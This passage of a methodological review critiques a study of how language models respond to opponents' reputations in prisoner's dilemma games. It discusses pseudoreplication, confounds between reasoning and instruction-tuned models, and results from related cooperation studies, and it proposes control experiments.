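### Many trials, few models

The intervals above measure only how much the results might change if the same five models took a similar set of trials again. Jung and colleagues draw conclusions about reasoning models and instruction-tuned models as classes, for which the number of trials matters much less than the number of models. Similarly, measuring three Spaniards and two Danes a thousand times each would give you their five heights very precisely, but would tell you hardly anything about whether Spaniards or Danes are taller on average.

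Lin (2025) explains in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* that when a study compares several models, the model is the experimental unit, and treating its individual answers as independent participants is an error called pseudoreplication. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) gives the example of a researcher who analyses 1,000 answers from one model as if they came from 1,000 people and gets confidence intervals that are much too narrow.

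A standard formula, which *GYROval* (2026) applies to model comparisons, shows how much this can matter. Repeated answers from the same source inflate the variance of an average by

1 + ρ(n − 1),

where n is the number of answers per model and ρ measures how much more alike two answers from the same model are than two answers from different models. With 1,000 answers per model and a ρ of only 0.05, the variance is about 51 times larger than it would be for independent answers. Three thousand trials on three models would then give about as much information about the class's average cooperation rate as 59 independent trials. A before-and-after comparison within each model, like the observability effect, avoids part of this problem because each model serves as its own baseline. It still leaves open how much the effect differs from one model to the next.

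The usual corrections need many models to work. *GYROval* cites a minimum of about 50, and warns that with 11 to 20 models, the false positive rate is 8% to 12% instead of the intended 5%. Lin recommends that researchers with fewer than five independent models treat their results as essentially descriptive and avoid generalizing beyond the models they tested. SODE has five models in all, but it compares a class of three with a class of two.

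With only five models, even a perfect separation between the two types would be weak evidence. There are ten ways to divide five models into a group of three and a group of two. If the type of model made no difference, the three reasoning models would still all score above the two instruction-tuned ones one time in ten, which is twice the 5% that researchers usually allow.

Jung and colleagues don't report the gradient or the observability effect for individual models, so readers can't tell whether the classes separated. The 30-round part of SODE suggests that caution is justified. In that part, they measured how much more each model cooperated with a generous opponent than with one programmed to exploit it.

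| Model | Class | Extra cooperation with the generous opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Reasoning | +0.53 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Reasoning | +0.33 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | Reasoning | +0.02 |
| gemma-3-12b-it | Instruction-tuned | +0.07 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Instruction-tuned | −0.12 |

The class averages are +0.29 and −0.03, but Olmo behaved more like the instruction-tuned models than like Qwen. With each model treated as one observation, an ordinary t-test gives a range of −0.33 to 0.97 for the difference between the classes (calculated here), which includes zero. If the reputation results vary this much between models, the averages in the paper may not describe any actual model.

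The five models aren't fully independent either. *Theoretical and Methodological Framework for Studying Texts Produced by Large Language Models* (2024) makes this point about language models in general. In SODE, two of the three reasoning models share some ancestry, because DeepSeek made its 7-billion-parameter model by further training a Qwen model.

The trials are also less varied than their number suggests. If the histories are no longer than five moves, as in the published example, only 62 different histories are possible. With two notices for each, a thousand trials would contain at most 124 different prompts, most of them repeated many times. Repeating a prompt shows how consistently a model answers it but gives little evidence of how the model would answer another version.

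### Differences other than reasoning

Suppose that the classes really do differ. It would still be unclear that reasoning was responsible, because the five models differ in other ways.

No company supplied a model to both classes, so any difference between the classes could come from the makers' training data or from how they taught their models to behave. The classes also differ in model size, since the largest reasoning model has 8 billion parameters and one of the two instruction-tuned models has 12 billion. Only the reasoning models wrote a thinking block, but the instruction-tuned models also wrote some reasoning before they chose, because the final answer lists the justification before the letter.

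Other researchers have faced the same difficulty. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) compares older models without extended reasoning, such as GPT-4o, with newer ones with it, such as GPT-5.2. The paper acknowledges that the two generations also differ in training data, scale and safety training, among other things.

A better comparison uses models from the same company. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025) comes closer by including both GPT-4o and o1, OpenAI's earlier reasoning model, in its one-shot games. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) goes further by running Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with thinking on and off. It also compares DeepSeek's V3 with its reasoning model R1. The effect on cooperation varied by company. R1 cooperated more than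 V3, the largest change of the three, while thinking made almost no difference to Gemini. These games didn't measure responses to a public score, but they show that the direction and size of reasoning's effect on cooperation can differ between models.

A single model can also drag down the average for its class. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a Llama model with 8 billion parameters defected in almost every round of its prisoner's dilemma games when it answered without reasoning, while the larger models mostly cooperated. SODE includes only two instruction-tuned models, gemma and a Llama of that size. If the Llama defected in every control trial and gemma cooperated in 40% of them, the average would be the reported 20%.

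### The human comparison

SODE tested no human participants. The paper describes the test as anchored in theories and experiments on human cooperation, and cites earlier work such as Wedekind and Milinski's, but no person has taken these 1,010 trials under the same conditions. It is therefore unknown whether a gradient of 0.532 is above or below the human level.

Engelmann and Fischbacher's results allow a rough comparison with people. In their experiment, the fitted helping rate was higher for recipients who had helped five times out of five than for those who had helped once, by 53 percentage points when the donor's own score was private and by 42 when it was public. These recipients would have SODE scores of +5 and −3, which are eight points apart, as are the average scores in SODE's high and low bins (+4 and −4). The models' gradients, averaged over public and private trials, were 53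 points for the reasoning class and 37 for the instruction-tuned class.

This resemblance shouldn't count for much, because the students played a different game, many times and for money. The observability effects differ more, at 37 percentage points for the students and 12 and 4 for the models, but the students' later partners could actually reward them.

Running the same prompts on people would remove some of these differences. Lin also requires researchers to show that a measure works the same way in people and models before comparing average scores. For example, a person might defect against a low scorer out of resentment, while a model might do so because its training text contains many descriptions of the prisoner's dilemma in which players do the same.

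### Short-sighted models that cooperate

Jung and colleagues conclude, mainly from the repeated games, that reasoning models show "hyper-rational myopia", meaning that they choose immediate gains at the expense of long-term cooperation.

The control trials do not fit this account well. A player who considers only the current round's points should defect in all of them, but the reasoning models cooperated in 60%, three times as often as the instruction-tuned models. Ten trials is a small sample, but it is enough to rule out that the reasoning models almost always defect, because even their widest interval has a lower bound of 31%.

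The models may have cooperated because they predicted that the stranger would cooperate, because they gave weight to the combined score, or for a reason unrelated to the payoffs. Short-sightedness can't explain their cooperation, and neither can foresight, because a private choice brings no later reward.

The reasoning models were also the more cooperative class in SODE's control trials, which is unusual. *Corrupted by reasoning* describes public goods games in which Llama-3.3-70B, a larger model without extended reasoning, contributed over 90% of its resources, while the reasoning models tended to contribute little and benefit from the others' contributions. In one reasoning trace, a model called free-riding "the optimal strategy to maximize personal gain".

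The two findings could be true of different models. For example, Qwen3-8B, which compared only current-round payoffs in the repeated game, may have defected in all 10 of its control trials, while DeepSeek's model and Olmo each cooperated with strangers in 9 of 10. The class average would then be 0.600.

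## Results from stronger models and from games with several rounds

The largest model in SODE has 12 billion parameters, and AI companies offer far more capable ones. Other researchers have given stronger models similar choices, but mostly in games with several rounds, where a model can also react to earlier rounds and plan for later ones. None of these studies compares a public choice with an otherwise identical private one, so they can help check SODE's reputation gradient but not its observability effect.

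### Near-total defection in single games

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash both with and without reasoning. The models played four games against each other and against copies of themselves. The prompts left out the games' names and called the choices A0 and A1. The model gave a percentage for each choice, and a program drew the action at random using those percentages.

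One of the four was a prisoner's dilemma in which both players get 2 points if they cooperate and 1 if they defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and a lone cooperator 0. Cooperating lowers a player's own score by 1 point and raises the partner's by 2, whatever the partner does. This is a pair of helping games with b = 2 and c = 1, plus a point for each player. Its advantage over SODE's payoffs is that a player gains no more by defecting against a likely cooperator than against a likely defector.

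In CoopEval, when the models played a game once and knew nothing about their partner, every model except GPT-4o defected almost all the time. GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in three of the games and about 20% of the time in the fourth, a public goods game. These single games resemble SODE's control trials, but there the reasoning models cooperated more than the others. In CoopEval, Gemini defected whether or not it reasoned first, and the instruction-tuned Qwen3-30B also defected.

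The instructions may explain much of this. Tewolde and colleagues told every model to maximize its own total points, which requires defecting in a single prisoner's dilemma. A model that defects has understood the game and followed its instructions, but it might cooperate with a stranger without that objective.

### Adding a partner's record

In the reputation games, each player met a randomly chosen partner every round and saw how that partner had played in the last three rounds. The prompt said that future partners would see the model's own choice and that there was an 80% chance of another round. In a second version, the record also showed how the partner's earlier partners had played before that, and so on back through the chain of partners. For comparison, the models also played repeatedly with a fixed partner.

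The table shows average payoffs on a scale where 0 means everyone defected and 1 means everyone cooperated. The overall averages are as published, and the figures for individual games are calculated from the published payoffs.

| Condition | Average | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveler's dilemma | Trust game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single game, no information | 0.072 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
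| Changing partners, basic record | 0.321 | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 |
| Changing partners, fuller record | 0.227 | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 |
| Fixed partner | 0.587 | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 |

In the traveler's dilemma, two sellers each name a price and the seller with the lower price wins a bonus, so each wants to undercut the other slightly. In the trust game, one player decides whether to invest with another, who then decides whether to share the returns.

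For the prisoner's dilemma, these figures are also cooperation rates, because each decision to cooperate adds 1 point to the pair's total. The models cooperated in about 10% of single games, 41% of rounds with changing partners and basic records, and 77% of rounds with a fixed partner.

In CoopEval, moving from the single game to the reputation game gave the models a partner's record to respond to, but also an audience and a future in which a good record might benefit them. The rise from 10% to 41% therefore isn't a reputation gradient. SODE, by contrast, varies the record and the audience separately.

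Direct reciprocity may also have contributed. Players could recognize each other by number, and random matching could pair the same two again. In the sample prompt that Tewolde and colleagues publish, the model's next partner is the agent it has just played, and the record includes their game. A model that cooperates there may be reciprocating its partner's earlier cooperation.

Payoffs were lower with the fuller record than with the basic one in all four games. If the extra information made no difference, this would happen by chance one time in 16. In theory the information should help, because it lets a player distinguish a selfish defection from a justified one. Tewolde and colleagues suggest that models may handle long histories badly, or that their own way of writing out the histories was at fault. People in Milinski and colleagues' experiment also made no obvious use of such information.

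The models could use the basic record when they had no temptation to defect. Tewolde and colleagues also ran a stag hunt, a game in which cooperating is the best reply to a partner who cooperates. The average payoff rose from 3.67 points in single games to 4.96 with changing partners and basic records, just short of the 5 points each player gets when everybody cooperates. With a fixed partner, it rose to 4.79.

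The advantage of fixed partners over changing ones may not match human behaviour. Tewolde and colleagues cite an experiment by Dufwenberg and colleagues (2001) in which people tended to give more under indirect than direct reciprocity. However, the people in that experiment were passing on help they had received rather than rewarding a good record.

### Cooperators and partners without a history

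CoopEval's closest equivalent to a reputation gradient is a breakdown of the models' choices by what the partner did in the previous round. In the reputation games, the models defected 80% to 100% of the time against partners who had just defected, and less often against those who had just cooperated. The direction is the same as in SODE. Surprisingly, the models cooperated more with partners who had no history than with those who had just cooperated.

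If the models were rewarding good conduct, they should cooperate with a known cooperator at least as often as with a stranger. But all the players started together, so partners had no history only in the first round. Comparing strangers with recent cooperators therefore also means comparing the first round with later ones. By the later rounds, other partners may have defected against a model, which could have made it less likely to cooperate with anyone, including good partners.

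Also, a player who cooperated in the latest round may not have a good record. The model was shown three rounds, and the player may have defected in the first two.

Researchers could separate these explanations by adding new players halfway through a game, or by hiding the record in some trials of a one-shot game. SODE hid the record, but in only 10 trials.

Tewolde and colleagues also had GPT-5.2 sort the models' written reasoning into 15 kinds of justification. In the reputation games, the models mentioned uncertainty about the other players' intentions or strategies in their reasoning for 58% of decisions. They occasionally cited reciprocity, meaning a wish to reward or punish, with fixed partners but not with changing ones. Judging by this reasoning, the models used the record to guess what the partner would do.

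### A shorter expected future

A player who cooperates to protect its reputation should do so more when the game is likely to continue. Let δ be the chance of another round. Defecting against a cooperator gains a player 1 point now. Suppose later partners can see the defection for three rounds and defect in response, so that the player gets 1 point instead of 2 in each of those rounds. The expected loss is

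δ + δ² + δ³,

which is 1.53 points for δ = 0.7, 1.95 for δ = 0.8 and 2.44 for δ = 0.9. If others punish in this way, cooperation pays in all three cases, and pays most when δ is 0.9.

Tewolde and colleagues tried all three values in the prisoner's dilemma and found something they call counterintuitive.

| Chance of another round | Basic record | Fuller record | Fixed partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 54% | 47% | 86% |
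| 0.8 | 41% | 36% | 77% |
| 0.9 | 32% | 41% | 84% |

With basic records, cooperation fell steadily as the expected future grew longer. The other two columns show no steady trend.

The way the researchers averaged the rounds could have produced this fall, so it isn't clear evidence against strategic reputation building. They ran each game for a fixed number of rounds and weighted each round by the chance that a game ending at random would have reached it. In a long game, the first round counts for 30% of the average when δ is 0.7 but only 10% when δ is 0.9. If cooperation declines as a game goes on, a lower δ therefore gives a higher average even if the models ignore δ.

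For example, suppose that models cooperate in 70% of first rounds, and that this rate shrinks by 13% with each further round. Over a long game, the weighted averages would be 54%, 46% and 32%, close to the published 54%, 41% and 32%. Such a decline is plausible because the models are more likely to cooperate in the first round. Unweighted cooperation rates for each round would show whether it occurred.

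### A reputation given in words

*Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, by de Melo and colleagues, compares models with people who did the same task in an earlier study. Each model plays 20 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma with one partner, who is presented as a participant from an online pool but is actually a program. The prompt describes the game as a choice between two investments. Each player gets 5 points if both cooperate and 3 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 7 and the cooperator gets 2.

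Before the first round, the model is told that the partner's reputation is cooperative, competitive or unknown. According to the prompt, this reputation comes from a questionnaire. A cooperative partner tends to seek the best outcome for both players, and a competitive one tends to look after themselves. The model gets a description of the partner's character but no record of how they have treated anyone.

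The partner then follows either a generous strategy, which always rewards cooperation and often forgives defection, or an extortionate one, which cooperates just enough to keep the other player cooperating. After each round, the model sees a picture of the partner's face, whose expressions fit a cooperative person, fit a competitive person or stay neutral. The three reputations, two strategies and three kinds of expression make 18 conditions.

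De Melo and colleagues tested three older models without extended reasoning, with 39 runs per condition, and three newer reasoning models, with 10. They report the influence of each factor as partial eta squared, which is

variation due to the factor / (variation due to the factor + unexplained variation).

| Player | Reputation | Partner's strategy |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.016 | 0.183 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.142 | 0.318 |
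| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.166 | 0.957 |
| GPT-4o | 0.660 | 0.717 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.238 | 0.863 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.248 | 0.685 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.385 | 0.954 |

The measured effect of reputation is 9 to 41 times as large for the models as for people. This ratio is misleading because the measure depends on how much players in the same condition differ from each other, and repeated runs of one model differ much less than people do.

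Suppose cooperation rates are 45%, 50% and 55% for bad, unknown and good reputations. If the standard deviation within each condition is 30 percentage points, partial eta squared is about 0.02, but if it is 5 points, partial eta squared is 0.40. The same 10-point response to reputation would look 20 times larger in the more uniform group. Differences in cooperation rates are therefore a better basis for comparing models with people.

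### Good, unknown and bad reputations

On average, the three newer models cooperated in 61.9% of rounds with partners who had a good reputation and 41.5% with those who had a bad one. This gap of about 20 points is smaller than the gradient for either class in SODE, but it is measured over all 20 rounds. After the first few rounds, the model has a record of the partner's behavior, so a description adds less information.

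De Melo and colleagues don't report how often the models cooperated with partners of unknown reputation, but we can infer it from their other figures. The models cooperated in 91.2% of rounds with generous partners and 17.7% with extortionate ones, an overall average of about 54.5%. The three reputations were equally common, so the rate for unknown ones must have been about 60%.

A good reputation raised cooperation by only about 2 points over no reputation, while a bad one lowered it by more than 18. The gradient in SODE can't separate these two effects, because it compares high scores with low ones. A model could have a large gradient because it avoids bad partners, even if it cooperates no more with good partners than with strangers.

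In the study of older models, the corresponding rates for good and bad reputations were 58.5% and 33.4%, though these averages include the human participants. The paper also gives 33.4% as the rate of cooperation with extortionate partners, which is probably a copying error. The rate with generous partners was 74.4%, and the statistical test for strategy implies a gap of about 50 points, so the rate with extortionate partners should be about 25%.

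### The first and last rounds

The first round comes closest to a one-shot test of the reputation gradient, because the partner's reputation is the only information the model has about them. Explanations that de Melo and colleagues quote suggest that the gradient was already present in that round. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash both mention defecting in round 1 against a partner with a bad reputation, and their explanations imply that they began by cooperating with a well-regarded one.

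These are single examples, but the researchers also looked for the simple rule that best fitted each model's choices. For the newer models, this was almost always to cooperate in every round when a generous partner had a good or unknown reputation. When a generous partner had a bad reputation, Claude's best-fitting rule was to defect briefly and then cooperate. The first round still differs from a one-shot game, since a player may cooperate in it to get 19 rounds of cooperation in return.

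The last round has the opposite problem. The partner can no longer respond, but the model has had 19 rounds to learn what the partner is like. The table shows how often players cooperated with a generous partner in the last round, combining the counts for the three kinds of facial expression.

| Player | Good reputation | Unknown | Bad reputation |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 57% | 53% | 47% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 100% | 100% | 100% |
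| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 84% | 71% | 65% |
| GPT-4o | 98% | 98% | 19% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 87% | 67% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The human gradient is about 10 points. With around 100 people in each group, its margin of error is 13 points, so people may not have responded to reputation at all by this stage. GPT-4o's gradient is 79 points, even though these partners had treated it generously throughout. Gemini 3 Flash's is 57 points, from 30 runs for each reputation. (The paper's text says that Gemini always cooperated when the reputation was good, but the counts show 26 out of 30.)

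In the last round, Claude Sonnet 4.6 always cooperated and GPT-5.2 always defected, so both have a gradient of zero. Over the whole game, however, reputation had a clear effect on both models. Looking only at the last round would therefore wrongly suggest that they ignore reputation.

The researchers asked GPT-5.2 to predict its partner's choice before each decision. In the last round, it usually predicted that well-regarded partners would cooperate, but it defected against all of them, as it did in CoopEval's single games. So it wasn't defecting because it expected its partners to defect.

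Gemini 3 Flash was less consistent across the two studies. It almost always defected in CoopEval's one-shot games but cooperated in 61% of these last rounds. Possible reasons include CoopEval's instruction to maximize points and, in the other study, the partner's generosity over the previous 19 rounds.

### A game in which cooperation is always best

De Melo and colleagues repeated the experiment with different payoffs, in what they call the harmony game. Each player gets 8 points if both cooperate, 7 if only one does, and 3 if neither does. A player now always earns more by cooperating, 1 point more if the partner cooperates and 4 more if the partner defects. Players who want the most points should therefore cooperate in every round and ignore the partner's reputation.

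The older models cooperated only about 60% of the time and still reacted to reputation, strategy and facial expression. Their explanations suggest that they defected out of confusion, rather than giving up points to punish a bad partner, as people sometimes do. Claude 3.5 Sonnet justified one defection by saying that it would earn at least 7 points, but defecting against a defector earns only 3.

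This affects how to interpret the older models' results in the prisoner's dilemma. If a model defects against a "competitive" partner even when it loses points by doing so, it may simply associate the word with defection. A reputation gradient in the prisoner's dilemma can't reveal this, because defecting there is always consistent with self-interest.

The newer models cooperated in every round of every condition, a total of 1,080 decisions in 54 runs. The same reputations that changed their behaviour in the prisoner's dilemma had no effect here. A fixed association between certain words and defection can't explain this, so the payoffs must have affected how the models responded. When the researchers set the models' thinking effort to the minimum, the only defection was by Claude, in round 5 of one game.

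Extended reasoning may not fully explain the newer models' results, because the two generations differ in other ways. The researchers also asked the newer models to explain every decision, whereas the older models gave no explanations in the main runs.

### More open-weight models

SODE's models are open-weight. De Melo and colleagues also ran six newer open-weight models, five times per condition. The six models' responses to reputation had little in common.

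Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5 hardly ever cooperated with a partner who had a bad reputation, even when the partner was generous. InternVL3.5-GPT-OSS cooperated most with partners who had a good reputation, less with those whose reputation was unknown, and least with those who had a bad one. Kimi-VL-A3B-Thinking and Llama 4 responded to reputation with little consistency, and sometimes cooperated less with a partner who had a good reputation than with one whose reputation was unknown. None of the six models cooperated fully in the harmony game.

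Qwen 3.5 and Kimi are both reasoning models, but one responded strongly to a bad reputation and the other showed almost no consistent response. This is another reason not to generalize from SODE's three reasoning models. The models in this experiment also had to interpret pictures of faces, and some may have done so poorly. Their responses to a plain text prompt might be less erratic.

### Groups that build their own reputations

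Vallinder and Hughes (2024) tested whether reputation can sustain cooperation within groups of agents, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash and GPT-4o. In their donor game, a donor gives up some share of its resources and the recipient receives twice that amount. Twelve copies of one model play, and the richest half survive into the next generation. Six new agents then read the survivors' strategies and write their own. This continues for ten generations.

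Donations grew over the generations among the Claude agents, hardly changed among the Gemini agents and shrank among the GPT-4o agents. But Claude's success depended on how much the first generation gave. In the three runs that succeeded, the first generation gave away 50% to 54% of its resources on average, compared with 44% and 47% in the two that failed.

The strategies show that agents can give little and still respond to reputation. One GPT-4o agent in the first generation planned to start by giving 20%, then give 10% more if the recipient had donated over half and 10% less if under half. A GPT-4o agent in the tenth generation still adjusted its donations to the recipient's record but started at 6%.

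However, the prompts encouraged this. Vallinder and Hughes told the agents they would see what recipients had done, asked them to write a strategy with that in mind, and reminded them of the strategy before every donation. Even an agent that had never thought of judging recipients by their record would probably do so after reading these instructions.

A better test is to change what donors see. Normally they saw the recipient's last donation, the donation that the recipient's partner had made before that, and one more step back. When they saw only the recipient's last donation, cooperation grew less among the Claude agents, and the weak growth among the Gemini agents disappeared. Vallinder and Hughes mention that donors may have used the extra steps to judge whether a low donation was justified, or just to gauge how generous the group was in general.

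*Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) replaced the record with gossip. In its system, ALIGN, agents play a donation game in which no pair meets twice. After each decision, the recipient sends the whole group a message about the donor in one of five tones, from praise to harsh criticism. Later donors can read all the messages.

Zhu and colleagues also worked out when cooperation can pay. Players alternate between donor and recipient, so a donor who pays c now can receive b in the next round. If γ is the weight that a player gives to a payoff one round later, helping is worthwhile when

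γ × b ≥ c,

provided that others help only those who have never defected. This has the same form as Nowak and Sigmund's condition, with the weight on the future in place of the chance of knowing a score. If everyone knows when the game will end, however, cooperation unravels. Nobody has a reason to help in the last round, so nobody has a reason to protect their reputation in the round before, and so on back to the start. The agents in Vallinder and Hughes's experiment didn't know how long the game would last, so they couldn't reason in this way.

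Without gossip, an open-ended game gives self-interested donors no reason to help. In that condition, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Llama 4 Maverick never helped, while Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite helped 8% of the time and GPT-4o mini 36%. Zhu and colleagues report that gossip consistently increased cooperation across the eight models they tested. Reasoning models tended to cooperate only when a good reputation could benefit them, whereas chat models often cooperated even when they had nothing to gain.

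That pattern fits strategic reputation building, but gossip also gives agents information about each other. A donor may help because it has read good gossip about the recipient, or to get good gossip from the recipient in return. ALIGN also has agents regularly reflect on how to serve their own long-term interests, which steers them towards strategic reasoning. To separate the two motives, researchers would need to let some donors read gossip without being gossiped about, much as Engelmann and Fischbacher gave only half of their players a public score.

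Zhu and colleagues say that RepuNet, a reputation system by Ren and colleagues (2025), included altruistic agents in its population. The overall cooperation rate then partly reflects how many altruists the researchers added, and only the other agents' choices can show a response to reputation.

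## Why a model might cooperate more with an opponent who has a good record

Jung and colleagues present SODE's reputation gradient as a measure of indirect reciprocity. A positive gradient supports that conclusion only if four things are true:

1. The stranger's record caused the difference in cooperation.
2. A player interested only in points would not produce the same difference by making mistakes.
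3. The model wasn't just using the record to predict the stranger's move.
4. The model was responding to how the stranger had treated others, and not applying a general rule that good people deserve help.

SODE's design supports the causal claim, because high and low scorers differ only in their score and the matching history. A model that just repeated the most common letter in the history would also produce a gradient. The other three claims are harder to establish.

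### A good record makes defection more profitable

Defecting instead of cooperating gains a player T − R points against a cooperator and P − S points against a defector. If the stranger cooperates with probability p, the average gain is

p(T − R) + (1 − p)(P − S).

With SODE's payoffs this comes to 1 + p, as before. If the model expects strangers to cooperate 10% of the time when they have bad records and 90% of the time when they have good ones, defecting gains 1.1 points against a stranger with a bad record and 1.9 against one with a good record.

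A self-interested player who never made mistakes would defect against both, for a gradient of zero. Economists often assume that players make expensive mistakes less often than cheap ones, which they can write as

Pr(cooperate) = 1 / (1 + e^(λg)),

where g is the gain from defecting and λ is how strongly the player responds to points. With λ = 1, the player mistakenly cooperates with 25% of the strangers who have bad records but only 13% of those who have good ones. The gradient is −12 percentage points, and other positive values of λ change its size but not its sign. SODE's gradients were +37 and +53 points, so self-interest with errors can't explain them.

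Plain generosity can't explain why a model would cooperate more with an opponent who has a good record, either. By cooperating, the model gives a cooperative stranger 3 points instead of 0, and a defecting one 5 instead of 1. If the stranger cooperates with probability p, the stranger gains 4 − p points on average and the model loses 1 + p. A model that values each of the stranger's points at w of its own should cooperate when w is above (1 + p)/(4 − p). That threshold is 0.28 for the stranger with a bad record and 0.61 for the one with a good record, so a model with w = 0.5 would cooperate only with the stranger who has a bad record.

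The public notice also gives the model no reason to favour high scorers, because it offers one point of reputation for cooperating, whoever the opponent is.

These results depend on the payoffs, as the table shows. The last row is a made-up example.

| Game | T, R, P, S | Gain from defecting | p = 0.1 | p = 0.9 | Gradient from self-interest with errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SODE | 5, 3, 1, 0 | 1 + p | 1.1 | 1.9 | Negative |
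| De Melo and colleagues | 7, 5, 3, 2 | 1 + p | 1.1 | 1.9 | Negative |
| CoopEval | 3, 2, 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Zero |
| Example | 5, 4, 3, 0 | 3 − 2p | 2.8 | 1.2 | Positive |

With CoopEval's payoffs, the opponent's record has no effect on the temptation to defect. In the made-up game, a good record lowers the temptation, and the error-prone player with λ = 1 would cooperate with 6% of strangers with bad records and 23% of those with good ones. A positive gradient in that game would therefore be weak evidence of anything social. SODE found a positive gradient even though its payoffs work against one, which makes its result more informative. Running the same trials with all three kinds of payoffs would show how much the temptation affects a model's choices.

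### Rewarding the stranger or predicting the stranger

Three explanations remain. The model may be rewarding the stranger's past kindness to others. It may be a conditional cooperator, which cooperates with anyone it expects to cooperate too, and use the record only to predict who will. Or it may have learned from its training text that good people deserve help, and apply this rule wherever it fits.

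Conditional cooperation can produce a large gradient without any interest in the past. Bauer, Liebich and colleagues (2023), in *Decoding GPT’s hidden “rationality” of cooperation*, use a formula by Charness and Rabin (2002) that can describe such a player:

U = (1 − w) × own points + w × the other player's points.

The weight w is higher when the player is ahead than when the player is behind. Suppose it is 0.6 when ahead and 0 when behind. In SODE's game, the player then values mutual cooperation at 3, exploiting a cooperator at 2 (0.4 × 5), mutual defection at 1 and being exploited at 0. Cooperating is worth 3p on average and defecting is worth 2p + (1 − p) = 1 + p, so the player cooperates when p is above one half. It cooperates with every stranger it expects to cooperate 90% of the time and with none it expects to cooperate 10% of the time, so its gradient is 1. It would treat a stranger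 just as well if a referee had forced the stranger to cooperate.

People may often cooperate because they expect the other player to cooperate. *Social Preferences and Cooperation* (2026), a theoretical paper, argues that cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma depends less on how altruistic people are than on how altruistic they believe others to be, and on how well that belief withstands doubt.

When players move simultaneously, cooperation rates alone can't show whether a model is rewarding an opponent's past kindness or predicting that the opponent will cooperate, because changing the opponent's record also changes that prediction. An agent that rewards kindness and one that acts on predicted cooperation can make identical choices in all 1,010 SODE trials, and more trials of the same kind wouldn't distinguish them.

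In CoopEval's reputation games, the models never mentioned reciprocity in their written reasoning, which favours prediction over reciprocity as the explanation. But Tewolde and colleagues had told the models to maximize their own points, which may have made them less likely to mention rewarding an opponent.

### A recipient who makes no move

The recipient in the helping game makes no choice, so a conditional cooperator has no move to predict. If a model still helps recipients with good records more often when its choice is private and the game ends there, it isn't doing so because it expects them to cooperate.

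In Engelmann and Fischbacher's experiment, human donors tended to favour recipients with high scores even when their own scores were private and giving could not improve their reputation. The language-model studies that used donation games had further rounds, so a model's decision to give could also depend on how it might be treated later.

CoopEval's prisoner's dilemma amounts to two helping games, in which each player decides whether to pay 1 point to give the other 2. A model could play the full game in some trials and, in others, only decide whether to help a stranger who has no move. The cost, the benefit and the stranger's record would be the same in both. If a good record raised cooperation by 50 percentage points when the stranger had a move and by 15 when the stranger didn't, predictions of the stranger's move would probably account for most of the effect. The prompt for the second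 version should also state that the stranger will never decide anything that affects the model, because a model that missed this might help to get something in return.

### Fixing the stranger's move

Another control keeps the prisoner's dilemma but tells the model what the stranger has chosen. Bauer and colleagues did this with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in a one-shot game where the second player sees the first player's move before choosing. Each player gets 30 points if both cooperate and 10 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 50 and the cooperator gets 5.

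In each prompt, the researchers asked the model what it would do as first mover, what it would do as second mover if the first mover cooperated or defected, and to estimate how likely a human second mover was to cooperate in each case. Economists call this the strategy method, because players give a reply to every possible move. The researchers ran the prompt 200 times per model and compared the answers with those of 96 people who had played the same game in an earlier study.

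| | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates after the other player cooperates | 65% | 93% | 47% |
| Cooperates after the other player defects | 69.5% | 68.5% | 16% |
| Cooperates when moving first | 24% | 88% | 56% |
| Expected chance of cooperation after cooperating | 59% | 65% | 49% |
| Expected chance of cooperation after defecting | 69% | 59% | 20% |

GPT-3.5 cooperated slightly less with cooperators than with defectors. GPT-4 cooperated 24.5 points more with cooperators than with defectors, and people 31 points more. These are old models, and they received no record of the other player, so the results don't show whether current models cooperate more with players who have better reputations. The method is still useful. *Can GPT Mimic Human Preferences?*, a later version of the paper, repeated it with GPT-4 Turbo, which again cooperated more than people and overestimated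 how much they would cooperate.

The replies to known moves also suggest how large a gradient prediction alone could produce. Suppose an agent uses the record only to predict the opponent's move, and its cooperation rate rises linearly with p from its rate against a known defector to its rate against a known cooperator. If a good record raises p from 0.1 to 0.9, cooperation rises by 80% of the difference between those rates. That is about 25 points for the people in this experiment and 20 for GPT-4. For a model that always copied a known move, it would be 80 points. SODE's gradients of 37 and 53 points are well within that range, but there is no way to tell how much of them is due to prediction without the five models' replies to known moves.

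Adding records to this design would answer the question more directly. Researchers would tell the model that a stranger has already cooperated, then compare how it treats strangers with high and low scores. They would do the same with strangers who have already defected. A model that uses records only to predict the stranger's move should treat all known cooperators alike. If it still favours those with good records, it is either rewarding them or applying a rule about whom to help.

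### Asking for a prediction

Asking the model how likely the stranger is to cooperate is easier, but the answers are harder to interpret. Bauer and colleagues found that when GPT-4's estimate of how likely a human was to return its cooperation rose by 10 points, its own cooperation as first mover rose by about 9 points. The increase for people was 5 points, and GPT-3.5 showed no significant link between its estimates and its cooperation.

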